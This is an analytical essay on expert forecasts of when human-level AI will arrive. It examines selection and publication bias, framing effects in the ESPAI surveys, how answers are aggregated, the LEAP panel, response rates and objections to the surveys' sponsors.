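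If the more optimistic half of the field specialises in AGI, the median AGI researcher will expect AI in 17 years and the median researcher in the rest of the field in 34. This gap is close to the real one, but only by coincidence, since the starting figures are invented. Real selection must also be less strict, because 2 of the 13 real AGI researchers were less optimistic than the AI median, whereas in this example every AGI researcher is more optimistic than everyone in the rest of the field.

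The field's mean depends heavily on how strong the selection is. If optimists made up 60% of the people entering AI instead of all of them, the mean would be 37 years, only three years below the population's. People choose careers for many reasons, including salary and academic strengths, so weak selection is quite plausible for AI as a whole. It is less plausible for AGI research, especially before about 2012, when few people would have chosen the subject unless they thought AGI was achievable.

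AI Impacts adds that people sorting themselves into groups doesn't by itself distort the overall average. In the example, the people who stay out of AI have a mean timeline of 56 years, and a survey of everyone would still average 40 years. The average is distorted when one group makes too many of the predictions. If 80% come from people in the field, it falls to about 30 years. In the MIRI archive, AI and AGI researchers made 29 of the 41 predictions since 2000, and AI Impacts found that 80% of the surveys it had recorded were aimed at them.

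Asking more outsiders would not fully solve this, because outsiders are selected too. If 40 years is the right answer, the people who stayed out of AI are as wrong as the people who went in. AI Impacts replies that the outside group is usually much larger, so losing its optimists hardly changes its average, and most of the bias should be in the smaller group. This is a good reason to discount AGI researchers' forecasts relative to those of other AI researchers. It is less useful for comparing AI researchers with the public, because the archive's "others" are six people who may know little about AI.

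### Which predictions people publish

Even within a group, people who expect AI soon are more likely to say so in public. AI Impacts (2015) gives several reasons. People like to state views that others don't share, and publishers prefer surprising books. Someone who expects human-level AI in ten years also has more reason to worry about its effects, and so to write about them, than someone who expects it in a hundred.

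The people collecting predictions can add to the bias. Kurzweil and the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor bet on whether, by 2029, a computer would pass the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a human in conversation. The archive recorded Kurzweil's side as a prediction but not Kapor's. Members of another group chose between predicting AI within 70 years, much later or never, but the original archive included only the predictions of AI within 70 years. AI Impacts tried to correct such cases.

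AI Impacts estimated the size of the effect by comparing public statements with surveys of similar people. People surveyed at a 2009 AGI conference had a median forecast of 2040, while AGI researchers' public statements had a median of 2033. For AI researchers, the medians were 2062 in surveys and 2051 in public statements. But AGI researchers in Kruel's interviews had a median two years earlier than that of AGI researchers' public statements. AI Impacts put the overall effect at less than a decade.

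This could be too low, because some public statements give a later date than the speaker expects. Someone who thinks AI will probably arrive by 2040 will say yes if asked whether it will arrive by 2060, and the archive will record 2060. Still, Grace (2015) found in *Update on all the AI predictions* that public statements since 2000 had a median of 2042, in line with recent surveys. Publication bias therefore can't explain much of why people expected AI around the middle of the century.

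### Did the AGI researchers know more?

AI Impacts accepts that its data can't rule out better knowledge as the reason for the AGI researchers' earlier dates. Later progress has made this explanation more plausible. Many forecasts that came due in 2025 and 2026 had underestimated progress, and the ESPAI forecast for HLMI has moved towards the AGI researchers' dates, as we would expect if those researchers knew more. Matthews, in *The AI people have been right a lot*, describes several people who staked their careers on AI mattering enormously. He thought it was a bad bet at the time and now admits that it succeeded.

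But people who were merely optimistic would also look good after a period of fast progress. Suppose a reader thought it equally likely that AGI researchers knew more or were just selected for optimism. Progress might have had an 80% chance of beating the typical AI researcher's forecast if AGI researchers knew more, and about a 50% chance if they didn't, assuming the typical forecast was a fair median. Seeing fast progress should then raise the reader's confidence that they knew more from 50% to about 62%. Fast progress is a good reason to expect human-level AI sooner, but a weaker reason to trust the next forecast from the people who predicted it.

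Matthews's examples have a similar weakness. They are people who bet correctly that AI would be important, but someone could get that right and still be wrong by decades about when AI would match humans. The AGI researchers' own median date, 2033, is seven years away.

Knowing why forecasters chose their dates would help in judging their predictions. They would deserve much more credit for correctly predicting that larger neural networks trained on more data would produce general abilities than for guessing the right year by luck. But Grace looked for the reasoning behind the predictions in the archive and found only a little. She guessed that most were closer to gut reactions than to careful models.

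Simon and Minsky could also have claimed to know more than their critics. They were as close to the work as anyone, but their dates were much too early. Most of the broader group that Michie surveyed in 1972 were more cautious. Someone who deferred to Simon's expertise in 1960 would have expected machines to be able to do any human job by 1980.

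## How the wording of survey questions changes the answers

Surveys reach researchers who would never have published a prediction, but the dates these researchers give depend heavily on the question. In October 2023, ESPAI's respondents forecast human-level AI for 2040, 2057 or 2116, depending on which version of the question they received. Each respondent received a version at random, so differences in their beliefs can't explain the gap.

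### Four rounds of the same survey

AI Impacts has used almost identical questions in every round of ESPAI.

| When researchers answered | Respondents | 50% chance of HLMI | 50% chance of FAOL | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| June–August 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| October 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

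The dates for the first three rounds come from Grace and colleagues. AI Impacts published the fourth round in September 2026, in *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, but its dates here come from a report by the Hungarian news site Portfolio. Portfolio gives the 2022 forecast for HLMI as 2059 instead of 2060, probably because of rounding.

Between 2016 and 2024, the forecast for HLMI went from 45 years away to 18, and the forecast for FAOL went from 120 to 74. The two sets of answers haven't become more consistent. Although the gap in years is now the smallest so far, the FAOL forecast was 2.7 times as far away as the HLMI forecast in 2016 and 4.1 times as far away in 2024.

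Since the questions hardly changed, wording is unlikely to explain why the forecasts moved. It matters much more when someone quotes a single date.

### How the survey splits its respondents

ESPAI is partly an experiment on wording. In 2023, Grace and colleagues asked one random group the HLMI question, about every task, and another the FAOL question, about every occupation. They received 1,714 answers to the first and 774 to the second. The inconsistent answers therefore came from different researchers. A researcher who had seen both questions might have noticed the inconsistency and given the same date for both.

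The survey also divides respondents between two question formats. Half get fixed probabilities and give the number of years until the event has a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of having happened. The other half get fixed years and give the chance that the event will happen within, for example, 10, 20 and 40 years. Each person gets the same format throughout. A forecaster with a settled view should describe the same probability curve in either format.

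Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, went back to the raw answers from 2023. These are the medians:

| What respondents filled in | HLMI | FAOL |
|---|---|---|
| Years until a 10% chance | 5 | 40 |
| Years until a 50% chance | 20 | 70 |
| Years until a 90% chance | 50 | 100 |
| Chance within 10 years | 10% | 0% |
| Chance within 20 years | 30% | 2% |
| Chance within 40 years (HLMI) or 50 years (FAOL) | 50% | 10% |

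Respondents in the fixed-probabilities group, who were given a probability and asked for a year, gave high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) a 50% chance of arriving within 20 years. The fixed-years group, who were given a year and asked for a probability, put the chance at only 30% within 20 years and 50% within 40. When Grace and colleagues fitted a curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves, the 50% point came at 17 years for the fixed-probabilities group and 34 for the fixed-years group. That 17-year difference is larger than the 13 years by which the overall forecast moved between 2022 and 2023.

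The effect also appears in forecasts of less remote events. Adamczewski found that about 85% of the fixed-probabilities group thought the automation of retail salespeople's work was at least 50% likely by 2043. In the fixed-years group, the median estimate of that likelihood was only 50%, so this group tended to expect automation later.

Nobody has shown why this happens. People who aren't sure what to answer may spread their probabilities over the scale in a way that looks reasonable, whatever years the question gives. The HLMI medians of 10%, 30% and 50% fit this explanation well. If it is the cause, asking about 5, 10 and 20 years would produce similar percentages and a much earlier date. But the FAOL medians of 0%, 2% and 10% are hardly spread out, so this can't be the whole explanation.

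Naming a year may also encourage people to imagine the event happening, while giving a probability for the next ten years may remind them of everything that would have to go right. Fixed probabilities are also awkward for someone who thinks machines may never do every job, because she has to invent a date. With fixed years, she can write 0%. The mean answer for a 50% chance of full automation of labor (FAOL) was about 784,000 years, so some respondents must have entered enormous numbers. These answers don't explain why fixed probabilities produce earlier dates, because they barely affect the median and would make the dates later.

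### Why jobs come so much later than tasks

Researchers surveyed in 2023 forecast that high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which is defined by tasks, was 24 years away, and that full automation of labor (FAOL), which is defined by occupations, was 93 years away. Since jobs consist of tasks, FAOL shouldn't come long after HLMI. It might even come sooner, because it requires only that machines *could* be built for each occupation.

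Grace and colleagues say they don't know what accounts for the gap. They point out that only the HLMI question includes the assumption that science continues "without major negative disruption". A respondent who fears a world war or a ban on AI research might therefore give FAOL a later date.

It would take an extraordinary amount of fear to produce the whole gap this way. Suppose HLMI has a constant chance of arriving each year, at a rate *h*, and a disruption that ends AI research for good has a constant rate *d*. The chance that human-level AI has arrived by year *t* is then

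$$P(t) = \frac{h}{h+d}\left(1 - e^{-(h+d)t}\right)$$

If HLMI has an even chance of arriving within 24 years of undisturbed research, *h* is about 0.029. For the 50% date to be 93 years away, *d* would also have to be about 0.029, which means the respondent would have to believe that, AI aside, there is an even chance that AI research will permanently end within 24 years. Few people believe that, and temporary disruptions would have to last for decades to have the same effect. The missing instruction may account for a few years of the gap, but probably not most of it.

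Respondents may also think about adoption when they read about jobs. Both questions tell them not to, but the word "occupation" brings to mind employers, unions and licensing boards. Specialists can make this mistake as easily as respondents hurrying through a survey. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of AGI forecasts, describes the FAOL estimate as requiring "economic deployment" as well as capability.

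The questions that come just before FAOL could matter as well. Grace and colleagues first ask the FAOL group when machines will be able to replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers. Respondents then name an occupation that they expect to be among the last to become automatable, and give a date for it. This leaves them with a very hard case in mind and a late date, and their date for FAOL can hardly be earlier. Respondents in the HLMI group aren't asked to think of a hard case first, so they may think of typical tasks and treat "every task" as "nearly every task".

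If this is the main cause, the later date could be more accurate, because the FAOL group has thought about the hardest part of the question. But the observers in the planning-fallacy experiments showed that thinking about obstacles doesn't always improve a forecast.

A future survey could easily test these explanations by asking some people which occupation will be automated last and then asking them about HLMI, while asking others about FAOL without any lead-in questions. If the order of questions is responsible, the HLMI forecasts should become later and the FAOL forecasts earlier. If people are thinking about adoption, the gap between the two forecasts should remain.

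### Forecasts about the respondents' own work

The four occupations in the FAOL group include the respondents' own, AI researcher. According to *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), the 50% dates in 2016 were 2027 for truck drivers, 2031 for retail salespeople, 2053 for surgeons and much later for AI researchers. The order was similar in 2023. Grace and colleagues plotted truck drivers and salespeople on a chart with an axis labelled from 2025 to 2035, and surgeons and AI researchers on one labelled from 2050 to 2150.

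This looks like vanity. People know the subtle parts of their own jobs but see only the obvious parts of other people's. Hinton thought of radiologists as people who interpret images, and an AI researcher may think of a salesperson as someone who fetches shoes. If so, researchers predict automation too late for their own job, too early for other jobs, or both.

The other reading is that AI research really would be among the last jobs to be automated. It involves choosing problems nobody has solved, and there are few routine cases to practise on. Also, if machines could do AI research, they might quickly work out how to do everything else. The median respondent gave roughly even odds to the argument that AI systems doing nearly all research would speed up technological progress more than tenfold in under five years. Someone who accepts that argument, and doesn't expect machines to be able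 to do the last jobs until the next century, can't easily expect them to replace AI researchers in the 2030s.

The survey can't separate these readings because only AI researchers took it. Suppose AI researchers predicted that their own job would be automated 40 years after surgery, while surgeons predicted a gap of only 10 years (both figures are invented). The 30-year difference would suggest that at least one profession was treating its own work as special, although surgeons might also know less about AI. If both groups said 40 years, the vanity explanation would look much weaker. Surveying truck drivers and salespeople as well would help show whether everyone thinks their own job is unusually hard.

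Between 2016 and 2023, the forecasts for truck drivers, salespeople and surgeons moved later, while the forecast for AI researchers moved earlier, by at least 13 years between 2022 and 2023 alone. These changes don't show whether respondents had overrated their own work and then corrected for it, or were responding to language models learning to write code while self-driving trucks ran late.

Researchers do expect AI to take over parts of their work soon. The 2023 respondents gave AI at least an even chance of being able to fine-tune a language model (adapt it to a purpose with further training) by 2028. They also expected AI to replicate a machine-learning paper sooner than it could produce a new one. The gap between forecasts for tasks and forecasts for whole jobs therefore appears even in the occupation respondents know best, so ignorance of other people's jobs can't fully explain it.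 Part of the gap is reasonable, because AI could do some of a researcher's tasks without being able to do the whole job. According to AI Impacts, people skipped the "AI researcher" question more often than any other in 2023, although 90% of those who saw it answered.

Grace and colleagues also produced a forecast without asking anyone for a date. They asked people how far their own area of AI had moved towards human-level performance since they began working in it. If someone has worked in an area for *y* years and thinks it has covered a fraction *f* of the distance in that time, then at the same pace the rest will take

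$$\text{years remaining} = \frac{y\,(1-f)}{f}$$

A researcher who thinks her area has covered a third of the distance in ten years would have 20 years to go at that rate. The median result across respondents was 19 years, close to the 24 years people gave for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and far below the 93 years for full automation of labor (FAOL).

This doesn't necessarily favour the earlier date, because HLMI requires machines to master every area, including the slowest, and half of the respondents' areas would still be short of human level after 19 years. On the other hand, the calculation leaves out acceleration. About 60% of respondents said that progress in their area had been faster in the second half of their time there, and only 17% said it had been slower. If progress in the example researcher's area had doubled in speed halfway through her ten years and continued at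 that rate, the area would reach human level in 15 more years instead of 20.

A researcher attached to her own project might exaggerate how far her area has come, which would make the resulting forecast too early, or she might be unusually aware of its unsolved problems, which would make it too late. The survey didn't ask her about anyone else's area, so there is nothing to compare her answer with.

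### Turning many answers into one date

Even when people have answered the same question, their group forecast depends on how somebody combines the answers. Suppose that A thinks human-level AI has a 50% chance of arriving within 10 years and B within 100, and that each expects a constant chance of arrival per year. Averaging the two dates gives 55 years. ESPAI's published forecasts instead average the probabilities that people give for each year, so the group reaches 50% when

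$$\frac{1}{2}\left(1-2^{-t/10}\right) + \frac{1}{2}\left(1-2^{-t/100}\right) = \frac{1}{2}$$

The solution is about 26 years. A gives an 84% chance that AI will have arrived by then and B gives 16%, which averages to 50%. The group's timeline is less than half as long as the average of the two dates, even though neither person's forecast has changed.

If B instead says 1,000 years, the average of the dates rises from 55 years to 505, while the point at which the averaged curve reaches 50% moves from 26 years to 49. A's forecast still mostly determines the early part of the averaged curve, because B's probability can't go below zero. B's forecast has much more influence later. Even with B's original answer of 100 years, the averaged curve takes about 132 years to reach 80%, whereas A's curve alone takes only 23.

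Averaging probabilities makes sense if A and B are equally likely to be right. Averaging dates can also be reasonable, but it is harder to defend with real data, because one person who answers "a million years" can make the average useless.

Adamczewski compared averaging respondents' probabilities with taking their median. In the 2023 data, the median gives later dates for low probabilities and earlier dates for high ones. Much of the difference at high probabilities comes from a sizeable minority of sceptics, who gave full automation of labour (FAOL) a low chance even centuries from now. Their answers keep the average below 80% until 2843. The median is less affected by how extreme those answers are.

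Respondents are so divided about FAOL that a single date represents the views of very few of them. For 2080 and 2100, Adamczewski found one large cluster of people who put the chance near zero and another who put it near 100%, so an average of around 50% would match few respondents' views.

Adamczewski's own forecast gives equal weight to the answers about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and full automation of labor (FAOL), and takes the median. It gives a 20% chance of human-level AI by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. For 2048, the middle half of respondents gave probabilities from 1% to 60%. Adamczewski is only moderately confident that combining the two questions is an improvement, and has very little confidence that the median is better than the mean. He recommends quoting the range from 2048 to 2103 instead of a single year.

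Another reason for some caution about the 2073 figure is that it falls between the two published dates largely because Adamczewski gave the two questions equal weight. If only one question misleads people, combining them reduces the error but doesn't remove it. Still, the combined figure is a fairer summary of the survey than the HLMI figure alone, which is the one most people present.

Adamczewski checked 20 articles that cited the 2023 results. Of the seven that gave a date for HLMI or FAOL, six gave only the HLMI date and one gave both. The sample is small, but it favors the earlier date, so readers of such articles usually see 2047 for HLMI and rarely see 2116 for FAOL. This bias comes from the people citing the survey, not from the researchers who answered it.

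The choice of curve mattered much less. The gamma curve used in the published analysis can match only two of each person's three points exactly. One respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave 99.98%. When Adamczewski instead used curves that pass through all three points, the group's forecast barely changed.

### When the same people answer again

Asking people again can also show how firmly they hold their forecasts. Zhang and colleagues did this in late 2019 for *Forecasting AI Progress*, by resurveying some of the people who had answered ESPAI in 2016. This group's 50% date for HLMI moved from 2062 to 2076. The group was small and the change could be chance, but there is no sign that three years of progress had made them expect HLMI sooner.

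Other answers in the 2019 survey moved the opposite way. Respondents put an even chance on AI writing a *New York Times* bestseller by 2034. The date from the 2016 survey was 2049 according to the paper on that survey, but 2059 according to *Forecasting AI Progress*, so the forecast moved at least 15 years earlier. The researchers suggest that new language models may have caused the change.

Respondents can become more hopeful about novels and less hopeful about everything else without contradicting themselves, but some of the change may have come from the questions. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) notes that Zhang and colleagues reworded many of the questions for the 2019 survey, including the definition of HLMI. Their version asked about "every or almost every" task, and leaving out the hardest few could make the date decades earlier if those tasks are the ones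 delaying HLMI. Because of these changes, the 2019 survey doesn't belong in the table of ESPAI rounds.

### The dispute over LEAP's scenarios

People reporting a survey sometimes misinterpret a question that the respondents understood. For example, the Forecasting Research Institute had to correct its 2025 LEAP report, which first gave 23% as the chance of "rapid" AI progress. Experts had actually predicted that 23% of the panel would say this scenario best matched the state of AI in 2030.

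The two figures can be far apart. Suppose one forecaster sees only a 10% chance of rapid progress. She expects 80% of the panel to choose that scenario if it happens, and 17% to choose it even if it doesn't, since people will disagree about what counts. Her expected share is

$$0.10 \times 80\% + 0.90 \times 17\% \approx 23\%$$

Another forecaster gives rapid progress a 30% chance, and expects 70% of the panel to choose it if it happens and 3% if it doesn't, so the share he expects is also about 23%. An average of 23% therefore fits both a group that thinks rapid progress is very unlikely and one that gives it a substantial chance. The original wording could have made the experts seem to think rapid progress was more likely, or less likely, than they actually did.

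"Best matched" is also a weak test. If progress fell short of every scenario, panelists would still have to choose one, presumably the slowest. This matters because the project aimed to map the "full spectrum of views" about AI, according to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025).

### What the inconsistency shows

ESPAI's respondents probably work out a date for human-level AI while taking the survey, many of them for the first time, and they have about 15 minutes for the whole questionnaire. The wording of a question then influences which obstacles and examples they think of. Misunderstanding is a less likely explanation, because AI Impacts tested the questions on people who described their reasoning aloud as they answered, and revised the questions accordingly.

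The framing effects are good evidence that researchers hold these beliefs weakly, but not that they lean towards early dates. Critics can quote 2040 to argue that researchers expect AI too soon, or 2116 to argue that they are complacent.

Wording can also make one group seem biased. If a company's staff are asked for the year by which human-level AI has a 50% chance of arriving, and academics are asked for the chance that it arrives within 40 years, the staff could seem 17 years more optimistic even if both groups believe the same thing. Grace found a gap of about that size, 18 years, between AGI researchers and other AI researchers in the archive of public predictions. A fair comparison has to ask both groups the same question, worded the same way.

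Short-range questions can show which form gets more accurate answers. Grace and colleagues asked about dozens of narrower tasks, such as folding laundry and transcribing speech, using fixed years for half of the respondents and fixed probabilities for the other half. As AI masters these tasks or misses the predicted dates, anyone with the raw data can check which half came closer. If the fixed-years forecasts are consistently too late, that would be a reason to prefer the earlier of the two HLMI dates, although the same correction might not apply to a forecast about every task at once.

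## Who is surveyed, who answers and who runs the surveys

Even a survey with well-worded questions can mislead if its respondents are unrepresentative. Organisers may invite a group that leans one way (a selection effect), or the people who reply may differ from those who don't (participation bias). *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* lists an excess of optimists among the known problems with expert surveys, but it cites AI Impacts for this, so it isn't independent support.

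### Do AI researchers expect AGI soon?

AI researchers as a group don't expect AGI within about five years. In the latest round of ESPAI, even the earlier of its two dates, for HLMI, was 2042. LEAP's forecasters answered a different question in April and May 2026, in which AGI meant a commercially available system that can outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system would have to do so on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in each job, and cost no more than five times as much as the person.

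The Forecasting Research Institute reports that the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that such a system exists. Assuming this happens, the median expert gave a 25% chance that it happens by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. The superforecasters also gave 80%, but their 50% date was 2047.

These dates leave out the 20% chance that the panel never agrees this century. A forecaster who gave the experts' median answers would put the overall chance by 2050 at 0.8 × 50%, or 40%. Her overall chance would reach 50% when her chance conditional on agreement this century reached 62.5%, halfway between the figures for 2050 and 2065. Her timeline in the usual sense is therefore about 2057.

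| Who answered | What has to happen | 50% date |
|---|---|---|
| ESPAI respondents, December 2024 | Machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people | 2042 |
| ESPAI respondents, December 2024 | Machines can do every occupation better and more cheaply than people | 2098 |
| LEAP experts, spring 2026 | AI can outperform strong professionals in all mainly non-physical jobs | 2050, if before 2100 |
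| LEAP superforecasters, spring 2026 | The same | 2047, if before 2100 |

HLMI should be harder to achieve than LEAP's AGI, because it includes physical work and every task. Yet ESPAI's respondents expect HLMI sooner than LEAP's experts expect AGI. ESPAI's respondents may be more optimistic, but LEAP also requires a product on the market and a panel that agrees about it, and either requirement could add years.

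In LEAP, experts and superforecasters answered the same question. If working on AI made people's forecasts too early, the experts should have given an earlier date than the superforecasters, who qualified by forecasting other things. Instead, the experts' date was slightly later. The heads of AI companies, by contrast, have mostly named dates in the 2020s or early 2030s.

Critics of early dates also cite a 2025 survey by a panel of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society. In it, 76% of respondents thought that scaling up current methods was unlikely to yield AGI. This doesn't show when they expect AGI, because someone can believe that more data and computing power won't be enough and still expect a researcher to find the missing idea within five years.

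Some researchers seem to believe both that AGI is here or at most five years away and that it needs a fundamental breakthrough. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) describes an October 2026 poll of 103 AI researchers by the news site Cybernews. The poll defined AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks it wasn't trained for. Of those who answered, 22% said that AGI already existed, 24% expected it within two years and 19% in three to five years. But 52% said that AGI needed a fundamental breakthrough. These shares add up to 117%, so at least about 17% of respondents must have expressed both views.

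The poll is weak evidence about researchers in general. Even a random sample of 103 people has a margin of error of about ten percentage points, and the poll's definition is much easier to meet than LEAP's.

### How LEAP chooses its experts

ESPAI's organisers invite everyone they can reach who published at certain venues in a given year, while LEAP's organisers look for prominent people. LEAP started in 2025 with 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 specialists in AI policy. Forty-one of the computer scientists were professors, 30 of them at top-20 institutions. The panel also had 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public. Most of the public group had been especially engaged participants in earlier research, and the organisers weighted the group's answers to match the US population.

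*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (LEAP) uses "experts" in a broad sense that includes economists. Policy specialists were the largest group, at 35%, while computer scientists and people from industry together made up less than half. This makes LEAP useful for learning what a government's advisers might say, but finding out whether AI researchers lean towards early dates would require the results for the technical groups alone.

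AI Impacts prefers to write to every author because readers can check who was eligible, whereas choosing participants by prominence depends partly on the organisers' judgement. Researchers may also have become prominent by making or attacking bold claims about AI. But prominent experts may know more, and LEAP asks them to explain their forecasts.

Unlike ESPAI, a survey that asks the same people repeatedly also lets its organisers check whether individuals changed their minds when a forecast changes. In summer 2025 and again in spring 2026, panelists forecast AI's impact by 2040 on a ten-level scale where level 8 is a "technology of the century". The Forecasting Research Institute found that, among people who answered both times, the average rose by 0.20 levels for experts and 0.39 for superforecasters. New arrivals can't explain these increases. But only 264 experts and superforecasters,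 out of a panel of about 400, answered both times, and people who keep answering a long series of AI surveys may be the ones who find AI most important.

### Do people in industry expect more?

LEAP's forecasts clearly show no large and consistent divide between professions. If money distorted forecasts, people in industry should expect faster progress than academics. LEAP's organisers compared their four expert groups, two at a time, on every question where a higher or lower answer clearly meant more AI progress. Of 408 comparisons, 32 showed a statistically significant difference, while chance alone would produce about 20. The excess is hard to interpret because the comparisons overlap.

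Disagreement within the panel was much larger. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a quarter of the experts gave AI an 81% chance of solving a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040, and another quarter gave it a 30% chance. The Millennium Prize Problems are a set of famous unsolved problems in mathematics. Knowing that someone works in industry is therefore of little help in predicting their forecast.

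This result applies to industry broadly. Only 20 of the 76 industry panelists worked for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia. If those 20 expected AGI ten years sooner than the other 56, the average for the whole industry group would be less than three years earlier than the average for the 56 alone, a difference the comparisons could easily have missed.

In ESPAI, respondents in industry and academia differed little in how good or bad they expected AI to be. Grace and colleagues report that the median respondent in industry gave "extremely good" outcomes a 12.75% chance, compared with 10% in academia. The median for "extremely bad" outcomes was 5% in both groups.

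A 2026 survey about the economy found a clearer split, with AI specialists forecasting faster economic growth than economists did. The specialists came from AI companies and AI policy think tanks. Their higher forecasts could reflect knowledge of what AI will soon be able to do or an interest in its success, and the difference between the groups doesn't show which.

One way to find out is to split each growth forecast into parts. If *p* is the chance of rapid AI progress, the expected growth rate is

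$$g = p\,g_{\text{rapid}} + (1-p)\,g_{\text{other}}$$

In an invented example, a specialist gives rapid AI progress a 30% chance and expects growth of 6% a year if it happens and 2% if it doesn't, so her overall forecast is 3.2%. An economist gives rapid progress a 10% chance and expects growth of 5% with it and 2% without it, so his forecast is 2.3%. If he adopted her 30%, his forecast would rise to 2.9%, so two-thirds of the gap between them comes from how likely they think rapid progress is.

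AI specialists may well know more about the chance of rapid progress. But if they also expect more growth within the same scenario, their better knowledge of AI is a poor explanation, because the scenario already specifies what AI can do, and the growth that follows is a question of economics. Loyalty to their field might raise their forecasts, or they might be overlooking obstacles that economists know about.

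Comparing specialists at think tanks with those in industry would also help. People at think tanks follow AI closely but don't usually own shares in AI companies, so if their forecasts are as high as those from industry, financial interest is unlikely to be the main cause. The survey also included short-range questions, and better forecasts from the specialists on those would favour the knowledge explanation.

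The samples may be too small for any of these tests. The organisers sent about 2,200 invitations to people in industry, perhaps including some duplicates, and ended up with 27 of them in the sample. They sent about 600 to people at think tanks and ended up with 24. Only around 1% of the industry invitations produced a usable respondent, and the people missing from the sample could hold quite different views.

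### Who answers ESPAI

In 2023, Grace and colleagues collected the names of about 21,800 people who had published at six leading AI venues the year before. They had working email addresses for 18,459 of them and received 2,778 responses (15%). Portfolio reports that in the 2024 round they wrote to 19,874 addresses and received 2,052 responses (10%). They then removed people they had invited by mistake, which left 1,580 responses.

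These response rates are low but not unusual. Grace and colleagues cite an analysis of 199 surveys that found a median response rate of 26% and an expected rate of about 10% for surveys sent to more than 20,000 people. AI Impacts reports that a similar survey of AI researchers in 2025 had a response rate of 4%. But the answers aren't necessarily representative just because the response rate is typical.

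The organisers tried to attract people who had no particular interest in the topic. The invitation described it only as "the future of AI progress", and they sent at least four reminders. They also offered $50, after a trial in which the offer substantially raised the response rate. About 1,000 people in the trial were offered the money and 1,000 weren't. The trial could also test for participation bias. If money attracts people who care less about AI's future, and these people expect HLMI later, then the early replies from the two groups should differ.

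Grace and colleagues looked up public information about 369 people who had answered and 589 who hadn't. People in industry were 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents, and women were 66% as common. Researchers with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to respond as the average person invited, and people in Asia were 84% as likely.

Differences in response rates bias the average forecast only if the groups also give different forecasts. People who took their first degree in Asia expected HLMI 11 years earlier than everyone else. They made up 39% of the respondents whose region is known, and would have made up about 46% if they had responded at the average rate. Correcting for their lower response rate would make the average forecast earlier by roughly 0.07 × 11 years, which is less than a year. This bias therefore makes the average forecast later, whereas critics usually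 allege a bias toward earlier dates.

Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethics researcher at the AI company Hugging Face, ignored her invitation because she doesn't usually do extra work for strangers. She told Scientific American that surveys like this probably attract more junior people. Judging by citation counts, she seems to be right. Grace and colleagues found that citation counts had no significant effect on HLMI forecasts. But they had counts for only 229 of the people who gave an HLMI forecast, and they split those people into four groups, so they could easily have missed a difference of several years.

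### How different would non-respondents have to be?

Since 85% of the people invited in 2023 didn't answer, their views could change the result a great deal. Suppose the true timeline for all the invited researchers was ten years later than the published one, so 2057 instead of 2047. Let *R(t)* be the average chance that respondents gave to HLMI within *t* years, and *N(t)* the chance that non-respondents would have given. Since 2057 was 34 years away,

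$$0.15\,R(34) + 0.85\,N(34) = 0.5$$

The published forecast gave a 10% chance by 2027 and 50% by 2047. A constant chance of arrival each year fits both points well, and it makes *R(34)* about 62%. The equation then gives

$$N(34) = \frac{0.5 - 0.15 \times 0.62}{0.85} \approx 0.48$$

If non-respondents' forecasts have the same general shape as respondents', the whole group's timeline would be ten years later with a gap of about 12 years between the two, meaning a 50% date for HLMI 36 years away for non-respondents and 24 for respondents. To make the timeline ten years earlier, non-respondents would have to expect HLMI about 11 years sooner than respondents.

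A gap of this size is conceivable, since it is close to the 11-year difference between the forecasts of people educated in Asia and those educated elsewhere, and smaller than the 17-year effect of asking for years instead of probabilities. The response rate alone therefore can't rule out an error of ten years in either direction.

Other evidence makes such an error less likely. People who are fascinated by AGI may answer more often and expect it sooner, but only 7.6% of respondents said they had thought "a great deal" about when HLMI would arrive. Even if all of them were certain that HLMI would arrive immediately, and none of them belonged in the sample, removing them would move the forecast only from 2047 to about 2050. A larger error would have to come from a difference between ordinary researchers who answer surveys and those who don't, and it isn't obvious why they would disagree by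 a decade.

The HLMI forecast moved from 2047 to 2042 between rounds, and it is much more believable that some researchers changed their minds than that people with later dates stopped answering. The response rate fell from 15% to 10% in 2024. If this happened because a third of the usual respondents left, and no one changed their mind, those who left would have needed a timeline of about 41 years, compared with 18 years for those who stayed.

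### The missing company staff

The team behind the 2024 round thinks that researchers at frontier AI companies, which build the most advanced systems, are probably under-represented. Portfolio reports the team's explanation that these companies have been publishing less at the venues from which the survey draws its names. Payments and reminders can't fix this selection effect, because someone who hasn't published at those venues never gets an invitation.

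These people are too few to change the published date much. Suppose they make up 5% of all AI researchers, the 2023 survey missed all of them, and they were all sure that HLMI would arrive within a few years. Including them would have moved the forecast from 2047 to about 2045.

The absence of company staff who don't publish matters more if they have learned something from unreleased systems that other researchers don't know. ESPAI's result is best read as the opinion of researchers who publish. It avoids some of the bias of company staff but also misses some of their information.

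Mitchell objected that the survey doesn't cover conferences on AI ethics, such as FAccT and AIES. People who publish there might answer questions about harm differently, though it is less clear that they would give different dates.

### The objection to the sponsors

Critics also distrust ESPAI because of who funds and runs it. The 2022 and 2023 rounds received money from Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Scientific American reports that AI Impacts has also received money from Effective Altruism Funds. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources, and many of its backers see AI as a threat to human survival. Such sponsors might welcome a survey in which researchers say powerful AI is close and dangerous.

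Thomas Dietterich, a former president of AAAI, read the questions and declined to take part. He said many of the questions came from an "AI-doomer" perspective, and he objected to having to assume that HLMI would eventually exist. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher, took part but regretted it, because the questions about extinction didn't specify how it would happen.

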